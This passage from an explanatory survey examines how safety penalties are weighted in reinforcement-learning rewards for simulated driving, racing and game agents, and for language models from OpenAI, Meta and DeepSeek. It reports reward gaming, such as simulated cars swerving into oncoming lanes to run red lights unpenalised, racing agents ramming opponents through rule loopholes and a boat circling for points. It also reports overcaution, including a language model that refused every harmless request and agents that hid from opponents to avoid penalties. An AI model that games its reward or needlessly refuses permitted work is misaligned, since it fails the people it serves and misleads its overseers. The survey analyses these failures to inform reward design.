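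Chen and colleagues add a second reward, based on what the car does in the CARLA simulator. It subtracts 5 points for a collision and gives nothing for progress, so the whole system may be more cautious than the first reward alone would make it. But the training code divides the discounted total of these penalties by 8 and cuts off anything below −1, to stop rare disasters from dominating the learning updates. Raising the collision penalty from 8 to 80 would therefore have no effect, and the clipped rewards for walking robots have a similar limit.

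*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a research institute of the carmaker Chery, uses a benchmark score as the reward. The score is multiplied by factors for collisions and leaving the road, instead of having penalties subtracted from it. If a path's collision factor is 0, its score is 0 however much progress it makes, so it can never score higher than staying still.

Multiplication ranks the outcomes correctly, but it also limits how bad a crash can be, because the score can't fall below 0. If standing still scored 0.5, a crash 0 and a perfect path 1, the indifference point would be a 50% chance of a crash, where driving and standing still have the same expected score. To lower that point substantially, the designer would have to score standing still almost as highly as a perfect path.

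Ma and colleagues tried adding a separate penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. They measured the average risk cost on 12,146 test scenes, where lower is better:

| Training | Average risk cost |
|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 0.0567 |
| Extra penalty when learning positions | 0.0575 |
| Extra penalty when learning headings | 0.0585 |

Neither penalty lowered the risk. With the heading penalty, scenes with an imperfect collision score fell from 204 to 201, while scenes with an imperfect road score rose from 497 to 522. These are small differences between single training runs, so they don't show that the penalties did harm. The original reward already scored the worst of these paths at zero, which may be why subtracting more did not help.

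### Thousands of drivers with random weights

In self-play, one policy controls every car in a simulated town and learns from all of them at once. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used this method in 2025 for a system called Gigaflow. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen built a similar system for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). They used a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to use the system in a real car.

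Instead of choosing one collision weight, they draw a new one at random for each simulated driver and include it among the policy's inputs. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. At 36 km/h, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points in a collision, or about 40 seconds' worth of waypoints. A driver with C = 0.1 loses less than one waypoint, and a driver with C = 0 loses nothing. The researchers wanted this variety, so that the policy would meet both careful drivers and drivers who largely ignore collisions.

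For a trip of eight waypoints, a crash halfway at 36 km/h scores 1 − 2C, ignoring the smaller terms. This is higher than the score for staying parked when C is below 0.5, so about half of these drivers would fail the crash-or-parked test. Even the most cautious driver, with C = 1, breaks even at one collision per trip, or about every 400 metres.

Yet Sisask and colleagues cite a Gigaflow result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or driving off the road. Gigaflow's weights may differ from theirs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The reason is probably that drivers rarely have to choose between crashing and staying parked. They can usually avoid a collision by braking or steering a little while losing almost no progress, so even a small penalty is enough.

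This limits what we can learn from the indifference point. It describes the worst driver that would still score higher than a parked car under a given reward, which can be far worse than the driver that training produces. The collision weight matters most when driving safely takes extra time, such as when waiting for a gap in traffic or slowing near a child who might step into the road.

The Gigaflow figure also comes from a simulation in which the other drivers followed the same policy. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on making self-play more like human driving, warns that policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

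Sisask and colleagues tested their policy in CARLA with every weight set to its maximum. Across three benchmarks, the better of their two models had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, a record broadly similar to Gigaflow's. In five of the 15 vehicle collisions, another car hit the model's car from behind or drove head-on into its lane, or the vehicles were already touching when the test started.

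Its worst problems had little to do with the size of a penalty. The training simulator marks a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises a car for crossing that line. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, go around the line and run the light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others came from a mismatch between how the training simulator and CARLA define a violation. A larger red-light penalty would only have increased the incentive to swerve into the oncoming lane.

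The reward also had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. The team watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to, and in 24% it did yield but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward had left out an outcome that mattered, and the fifth check in the audit covers this kind of omission.

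When the policy takes the reward weights as inputs, an engineer can change how cautious the car is without retraining the policy. The engineer can also measure how the car's behaviour changes, but someone still has to decide which setting to use on the road.

### What happens to collisions when the weights change

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons of collision weights in a driving task. The researchers trained a simulated car and a simulated pedestrian to avoid each other while the car turned right at a junction. The encounters were deliberately dangerous, to produce realistic near misses for testing other driving systems, so the collision rates don't measure the risk in ordinary driving.

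The reward is a weighted sum of three parts, with weights that add up to 1: −200 for a collision, +100 for reaching the goal, and a term that keeps speeds realistic. The table orders the seven fixed settings by break-even rate. This is the share of encounters that could end in a collision before standing still would score better, leaving out the speed term.

| Weights (collision, goal, speed) | Break-even collision rate | Measured collision rate | Goal reached |
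|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 10% | 11.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 14% | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 33% | 13.8% | 76.4% |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 33% | 15.3% | 72.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% | 18.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 60% | 21.7% | 78.6% |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 69% | 23.5% | 77.9% |
| Adaptive | not reported | 8.3% | 81.2% |

The setting with the largest collision weight did not have the fewest collisions. The ratio of the collision weight to the goal weight predicts the order of the collision rates, and rewards that tolerated more collisions produced more, but the relationship is loose. Between the first fixed setting and the last, the break-even rate rises about sevenfold, while the measured rate only doubles. Three settings with the same ratio also have measured collision rates ranging from 13.8% to 18.4%, either because of the speed term or by chance.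 Pu and colleagues don't report how much the rates vary between repeated training runs.

The adaptive scheme had the fewest collisions and reached the goal most often. After each episode, it increases the weight of whichever part of the reward had the largest average size. Frequent collisions therefore raise the collision weight, but it can fall once they become rare. In the schedule that Knox and colleagues suggested, by contrast, the weight rises to a value chosen in advance. Because the paper doesn't report the adaptive weights at the end of training, readers can't work out how much risk the final reward accepted.

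The values of −200 and +100 came from an earlier paper on driving in CARLA. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) also used weights from earlier work for colliding, leaving the road and reaching the goal.

### What companies disclose

Li Auto's and Chery's researchers published weights for research systems, which they tested in simulation or on recorded drives. The cars those companies sell may use different rewards, or no reinforcement learning at all, so we can't infer their settings from the published weights. The Gigaflow result also comes from simulation.

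Regulators ask for different information. Knox and colleagues describe two reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars on its roads. One gives the miles driven per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. The other covers each collision, and outsiders sometimes use it to calculate miles per collision.

These figures describe how the cars performed, and nobody can infer a collision weight from them. A car might crash rarely because its designers penalised collisions heavily, because it had good sensors, or because it drove on easy roads. A nervous safety driver who takes over early will also lower the miles per disengagement and probably raise the miles per collision, even if the software stays the same.

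## What does game AI show about penalising bad conduct?

Sony AI's racing agent, GT Sophy, had to beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players without ramming them. Its developers set the reward weights by hand. Early versions were too timid, and later ones were so aggressive that stewards would have disqualified them. The team fixed this by changing the mix of collision penalties, improving the training opponents, and having a committee choose among the finished policies. The weights alone therefore don't explain how the agent behaved.

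### Eight reward terms

Gran Turismo Sport is a realistic racing game for the PlayStation. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, call GT Sophy's reward a "hand-tuned linear combination" of these terms, with separate weights for each of three tracks:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the track, or zero while off course |
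| Passing bonus | Metres gained on a nearby opponent, negative for ground lost |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course, multiplied by speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a different direction from where they point |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | The squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front |
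| Unsporting-collision penalty | A fixed amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault |

Only the last three penalise contact with other cars. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the closing speed, so hitting a car at five times the speed brings a penalty 25 times as large. The any-collision penalty is the same for a light touch and a heavy crash, and it doesn't increase when the car hits two others at once.

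The team used a different version of the reward for the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h. It left out tyre slip, was the only version to include the unsporting-collision penalty, and multiplied time off course by speed instead of speed squared. The team dropped the square to keep the values from exploding, so the off-course penalty reflects what the algorithm could handle as well as how bad it is to cut a corner.

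### Who caused the collision?

The racing game signals when two cars touch, but not who was to blame. In human races, stewards judge each incident using ambiguous rules and a lot of context. Suppose a driver brakes for a corner a fraction of a second early and the car behind runs into them. Stewards may penalise the driver behind, even though the driver in front made the mistake. A formula that reproduced that verdict would have to account for what the driver behind should have expected.

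Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to penalise a racing agent for collisions. The team began by penalising every collision, but the agent sometimes braked needlessly around opponents or gave way to them. The team then tried to penalise only collisions the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. With every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised.

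Just over a week before the first public race, held in July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively. In the remaining week, the team switched to a small penalty for any collision plus larger ones for flagrant cases. The small penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to all contact. The larger ones punished clear misconduct without making the agents avoid every nearby car.

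### Rammers and yielders

An invented example shows how a collision penalty can be too small or too large. Suppose overtaking is worth 10 points. With a penalty of 5, a driver who hits the opponent on every pass still gains 5 points each time. With a penalty of 100, a driver who makes contact on one pass in five loses an average of 10 points per attempt, and would do better never to overtake.

When Sony's team trained a racing agent with very large collision penalties, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone. Like the delivery robot that never left its depot, it avoided penalties by staying out of the way. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it "much too unsportsmanlike".

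As with the driving rewards, the same penalty deters a skilled driver less. A driver who made contact on only one pass in 50 would gain 8 points on average by overtaking. This fits Sony AI's explanation that the any-collision penalty made early agents timid but not later ones because the later agents could drive safely close to other cars and had trained against better opponents.

The choice of training opponents could by itself make agents collide too often or race too timidly. The team trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents avoided other cars and were uncompetitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best at both avoiding collisions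 and competing. A collision penalty weight that suits one set of opponents may therefore be wrong for another, much as Booth's rewards stopped working when the algorithm changed.

### From 70–86 to 104–52

Four copies of GT Sophy raced four top Japanese players on 2 July 2021 and again on 21 October. Points at Sarthe counted double.

| GT Sophy–humans | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40–38 | 54–24 |
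| Sarthe | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| **Total** | **70–86** | **104–52** |

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the July defeat to three faults at Sarthe:

- One car spun when it switched in mid-corner between a policy for driving alone and one for driving in traffic. The team replaced the two with a single, deeper network.
- The cars slowed down when an opponent was still well ahead, a situation they had rarely met in training. The team added practice scenarios and removed a misleading input.
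- One car braked and let a human back past on the last lap. Its training opponents had been too slow to retake a position, so the team trained better ones.

The agent mainly lacked practice, though the second and third faults look like effects of an excessive collision penalty. An engineer who saw only the braking might have cut the penalty and made the agent a more dangerous driver.

Wurman and colleagues mention "small modifications to some features and rewards" between the races but don't give the old and new values. With so many other changes, we can't tell how much the reward contributed to the win.

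There is also no clear evidence that conduct improved. In July, GT Sophy's four cars received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. In October, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe alone, against one penalty and two warnings for the humans. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but the agent won by a wide margin without an obvious increase in fouls.

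### Who judged the result?

People made the final decisions about conduct. Training produced thousands of saved policies, which differed slightly in skill even late in a run. The team first filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, then tested the remaining ones in set situations such as race starts. A committee studied the rankings, plots and videos, picked a few candidates and raced them against each other. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the best ones and gave their opinions.

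Those opinions also influenced the weights. The crowded start at Sarthe caused so much bumping that the team tried many variations of the reward until the test drivers found one acceptable. In the October race, the cars used the resulting policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

Wurman and colleagues describe trial and error with unusually good judges, but they don't report how many variations they tried or how they arrived at particular values. The supplement lists learning rates and network sizes, but its sample code calls the reward function without showing it.

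### What Sony has published since

GT Sophy became a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7 in 2023. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the reward as the result of "years of iterative design". *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) presents a later agent that drives from camera images. Its reward still combines a constant penalty for any contact with another that grows with the square of the speed difference. It also penalises hitting barriers, but this is to stop the agent from cheating by bouncing off them to turn faster.

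Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write the reward, including its weights. The instruction was to win while obeying the rules of motorsport and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the system trained agents on five candidate rewards, a second model picked the best agent, and a researcher commented on it. An agent passed the conduct test if it spent no more time touching other cars or off course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

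| Method | Passed the conduct test | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made a large difference to conduct, even though a model wrote all the numbers. But the test can miss rare incidents, because Ma and colleagues kept only the middle half of each agent's races by performance. An agent that behaved terribly in one race in ten could still pass.

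The researchers also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents against the same instruction. The model's choices matched theirs 74% of the time. People who judged the same pair agreed with each other 79% of the time, so a model that perfectly copied one person's preferences would still conflict with another's about a fifth of the time.

### OpenAI Five and penalties that serve winning

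OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and beat the world champions in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published all its reward weights. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
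| Own hero dies | −1 |
| Team's courier dies | −2 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

None of these negative weights penalises bad conduct. Killing an enemy has a weight of −0.6 because a kill also earns a lot of gold and experience, and the total reward would otherwise be too high. A negative weight in this reward is therefore not necessarily a safety term.

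The team wrote the reward once, at the start, from its members' knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues report only minor tweaks when new versions of the game came out, although they also allude to small improvements in the weights in their log of changes. They never tuned the formula for a hero's health.

They could do this because wins gave them an independent check on the agent. In a small experiment, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned much more slowly, but still consistently beat a hand-written opponent. Another test suggested that the team's penalty for being in the wrong part of the map, meant to stop all five heroes from crowding together, had been of little use. The check also showed that shaped reward didn't always track winning. Setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unmodified version to about 55%, while its shaped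 reward stayed about the same.

Sony had race results to check against too, but a race result can't show whether a driver was fair. For that, the team needed stewards and test drivers. (Researchers at the game company Ubisoft have worked on stating such requirements as constraints instead of penalties.)

### The boat that went in circles

People often cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as an example of a badly designed reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the game's score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly.

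The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

The fault in CoastRunners lay in what the score rewarded, and OpenAI's account involves no mis-set safety weight. A penalty for crashing might only have made the boat circle more carefully. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. CoastRunners is therefore good evidence that a proxy can fail, but it is not good evidence that hand-tuning a collision penalty is dangerous.

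### What carries over to physical machines

Games allow experiments that would be impractical on a road. Sony trained each racing policy on 21 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days, and could run the same race repeatedly with one penalty removed. It could also put an over-aggressive agent on a track with expert drivers and learn from their complaints, because a crash lost them only time. Human opponents matter because agents that train only against copies of themselves never encounter the small mistakes people make.

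The size of the penalty is much harder to carry over to real roads. Motor racing allows some accidental contact, and when stewards punish a driver, the game slows the car to 100 km/h in certain zones. A foul therefore loses the driver time, which the team can weigh against the time gained by driving aggressively. On real roads, there is no agreed rate for weighing a pedestrian's injury against a faster journey.

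Test drivers, like the engineer watching the delivery robot, will miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million kilometres hardly matters in a game, but in a large fleet of cars it could injure people every day.

OpenAI warned of a related problem in 2016. An agent that learned what to value from many racing games, where leaving the road has minor consequences, might wrongly conclude that the same is true when the stakes are higher.

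## How do language-model developers weigh safety against helpfulness?

Some language-model developers add a safety score to a helpfulness score, some multiply the two, and some switch between them depending on the question. Most publish their settings without explaining them. The clearest exceptions are OpenAI's rule-based rewards, whose weights came from a fitting procedure, and a therapy chatbot whose developers tried four safety weights and reported the results. The mix of training questions and the instructions to human judges also affect the balance, and can make a model more cautious even if the weights stay the same.

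### InstructGPT's single score

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had no separate safety term. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers and OpenAI fitted one reward model to their rankings. For a question x and an answer y, the reward was

R = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before reinforcement learning. The second part, the KL penalty, is needed because a reward model predicts human judgments imperfectly, and a language model that drifts too far from π₀ can produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

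OpenAI set β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model, to 0.02. Suppose training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a 200-token answer 10% more likely than before. The logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities is then about 19, and the penalty is 0.38 points, which cancels the score advantage of an answer that judges would prefer 59% of the time. With a β of 2, the penalty would be 38 points and the model could hardly change. OpenAI tried several values and found that 0.01 to 0.02 did best, while 0 and 2 both did poorly. β is not a safety weight, because it holds the model close to its earlier version whether or not that version was safe.

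OpenAI's instructions to its contractors set the balance between safety and helpfulness. When contractors ranked answers for training, they put helpfulness first even if a user had asked for something potentially harmful, because the alternative required difficult design decisions that OpenAI left for later. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, OpenAI wrote, "this is what we really care about". The reward and the task metric were therefore based on different priorities for the questions where safety mattered most. Changing β could not have fixed this, because the reward contained no separate measure of harm.

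### Llama 2's switch

Meta fitted two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness (R_h) and one for safety (R_s), with scores between 0 and 1. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining them:

R = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag, or if R_s < 0.15

R = R_h otherwise

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. It set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, but gives no reason for the difference.

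On a tagged prompt, the reward depends only on the safety score, so a curt refusal and a thoughtful, safe answer earn the same reward if the safety model rates them equally. On other prompts, the reward is the helpfulness score unless the safety score falls below 0.15, in which case the safety score replaces it. The reward for an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 would therefore drop from 0.9 to 0.14 if its safety score fell from 0.16 to 0.14. That answer would still outrank a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05, because the rule treats safety and helpfulness scores as if they shared a scale.

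Meta reports that on its safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers (recall). The reward function would score the other 45% of unsafe answers on helpfulness unless the prompt was tagged. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also wrongly flag more safe ones. Meta doesn't explain why it chose this balance.

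Meta trained six versions of the model, each with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. It scored their answers with its own reward models. More safety data raised the average safety score and removed many of the worst answers, while average helpfulness stayed level.

The versions with more safety data also refused more harmless requests. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness test set. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The average helpfulness score could stay level because few ordinary questions contain words like "bomb". A chemistry teacher or a crime novelist would probably get false refusals more often than average.

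### Fitting the weights to ranked answers

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method that adds safety terms to a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ terms are a second language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The reward uses 18 to 23 terms, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy.

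The researchers did not choose the weights directly. They started from a written policy on which requests to refuse and how, and had a language model write four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. They then looked for the weights that minimised the average of

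max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

over all the ranked pairs. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions 3 points and a polite refusal 0.5. The safety terms then have to favour the refusal by at least 3.5 points. If the helpfulness scores were twice as large, the safety terms would have to favour it by 6. The procedure thus finds a conversion between the two scales that an engineer would otherwise have to guess. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

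A ranking gives the order of the answers but not how much worse one is than another. The loss sets the same target, a one-point lead, whether a polite refusal is ranked above a rude one or a rude refusal is ranked above bomb instructions. Mu and colleagues also describe some remaining trial and error, in which developers repeatedly check the fitted reward and change the set-up if it ranks answers wrongly.

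Researchers on the team compared three large models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarise each model's results with an F1 score, which gives equal weight to avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals. The model trained with rule-based rewards scores 97.1, and the model trained on human rankings scores 91.7. The equal weighting is itself a choice about how much safety should count. Anyone who considers an extra percentage point of unsafe answers more than about 4.5 times as bad as an extra point of needless refusals should prefer the model trained on human rankings.

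#### Hand-set weights

They also tried setting the weights by hand on a smaller model. A perfect answer earned 1, an acceptable one a third of a point, a poor or illogical one lost a third, and one with forbidden content lost 1. A second version multiplied all of these by ten. (The appendix appears to swap two column headings, so the labels here follow the paper's text.)

| Weights | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
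|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The fitted weights produced the fewest needless refusals but the most unsafe answers, so fitting traded some safety for helpfulness. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten cut unsafe answers from 3.8% to 1.4%. Needless refusals rose from 9.7% to 12.3%, but the standard errors are too large to rule out chance. The largest effect was on the style of refusals, which almost never matched the policy at the smaller weights.

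#### The model that refused everything

The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety rankings refused every harmless request in their evaluation. Only a third of the ranking data for harmless requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety examples made up 1% of its training data.

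The team fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless request with a stock refusal, then trained the model that appears in the table above. The problem came from the instructions to annotators, which asked for diverse answers without specifying how many should be refusals, and not from a safety weight set too high. Mu and colleagues later found that changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts during reinforcement learning also shifts the balance between safety and needless refusals, even with the same reward formula.

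### Adding or multiplying?

OpenAI used a different rule for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness (h) and for compliance with OpenAI's safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1, and multiply:

r = h × s

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score (h) by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. A severe violation gets a safety score (s) of 0, and minor, borderline violations get intermediate scores.

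Suppose a user asks how to fire fireworks electrically from a distance. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | h | s | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| General overview with one detail too many | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Adding the scores puts the full instructions above the overview, and multiplying them reverses that order. A developer who adds the scores cannot make the overview the best of the three answers by changing the weight on safety. The overview beats the full instructions only when that weight is above 1.33, and it beats the bare refusal only when the weight is below 0.9. A weighted sum tends to favour extremes, while a product favours answers that do reasonably well on both safety and helpfulness.

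Multiplying h by s uses no explicit weight, but it still sets a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. Halving s lowers the product as much as halving h, so the tradeoff depends on how graders score borderline answers. In this example, the product also ranks the full instructions above the bare refusal. That ranking would change only if graders gave the instructions an s below about 0.056.

As with the driving rewards, multiplying scores limits the penalty for a terrible answer, so instructions for a nerve agent and a blank reply would both score 0. Giving good refusals a high reward can still make the model more cautious, much as a larger safety weight would.

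Yuan and colleagues explain why they multiply the safety and helpfulness scores but don't report trying a sum or another rule. They compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse or comply and one trained with the new method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the other, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with crimes. The two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

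The method's clearest benefit may be that the model's unsafe answers are less harmful. Among unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair differed in the same direction.

### One score per question in DeepSeek-R1

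The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided combining safety and helpfulness on any single question. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. Every general question belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the answer. The total reward was a plain sum:

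R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, R_general comes mainly from the helpfulness or safety model, and R_language rewards the model for reasoning in one language. DeepSeek says that accuracy and format count equally within the reasoning reward, but gives no weights for the three main terms.

A weight would do less here than in most of the systems described so far. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and converts each reward to

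A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If only the safety score differs among the 16 answers, multiplying it by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, and A stays the same. The weight matters only when another term varies within the same group. On questions with only one main score, the developer controls the balance mostly through the share of safety questions in the training mix.

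DeepSeek also limited how long the preference scores could influence the model. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and general questions with preference rewards appeared only in the last 400. The company had found that longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for reasoning problems. DeepSeek explained the short exposure but not the equal weighting. The limit applied to both reward models, so DeepSeek reduced the risk of hacking partly by giving the safety score less time to influence the model.

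DeepSeek set its KL coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value, although the two algorithms scale rewards differently. It also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only recent drift. Some developers have dropped the penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training an Nvidia model on tasks such as programming and document analysis with no KL penalty.

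### Settings in recent training recipes

Several recent papers state the size of their safety rewards:

- *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt and up to 0.5 on a merely sensitive one. It subtracts 0.4 for each fault in how the model looks up its safety rules.
- *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives a weight of 1.0 to a safe and correct final answer and 0.3 to useful reflection along the way.
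- *RAPO* (2026) adds a score of −1, 0 or 1 for reasoning about risk to a general score of −1 or 1, with no further weights.

None of the three explains how it derived these values or reports tests of alternatives alongside them. *RAPO* leaves out the weights, which is also a choice, because the range of each score then determines how much that score counts.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) rescales its helpfulness score to run from 0 to 1, like its safety score, so that both signals stay relevant. This keeps one score from overwhelming the other, but it also changes what the helpfulness score rewards. If the rescaling uses the standard logistic function, raw scores of 0 and 2 become 0.50 and 0.88, while 4 and 6 become 0.98 and 0.998. Improving a poor answer then raises the reward far more than improving a good one by the same amount.

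An all-or-nothing reward can also contain a strong judgement about safety. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives 1 point for a safe answer to a harmful prompt and 1 point for an answer to a harmless prompt that is both safe and not a refusal. Everything else gets 0, including dangerous answers and needless refusals. Suppose a question about picking locks could be harmful or harmless, and a full answer would be unsafe if it were harmful. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the question is more likely to be harmless. A developer who thought one dangerous answer was as bad as nine needless refusals would want the model to answer only if the question was at least 90% likely to be harmless.

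*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a model rewarded only for safety could learn to refuse everything, much as a robot could avoid accidents by never leaving its depot. Its alternative reward combines safety, helpfulness and a low refusal rate.

#### Weights derived from ratings

*ENCORE* (2025) derives the weights for a set of safety rules from the ratings that answers receive under each rule. It gives less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning they are spread almost evenly over the scale. The stated reason is that such ratings are little better than chance at predicting which answer people prefer. This method calculates the weights instead of guessing them, but it measures how informative each rule is, not how serious the harm is. A rule about a rare catastrophe and a rule about rudeness could get the same weight if their ratings had the same entropy.

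#### Balance set by data and written principles

Other developers make the trade-off before reinforcement learning starts. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built pairs of answers in which the worse answer was either an unsafe response to a harmful prompt or a refusal of a harmless prompt, and trained a single reward model on both kinds of pair. This guards against the shortage of examples of bad refusals that ruined OpenAI's first human-data model. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained a reward model to follow written principles and used those principles to guide behaviour on subjects including safety. With this design, a developer can change the balance by editing a principle, although the numerical effect may be hard to predict.

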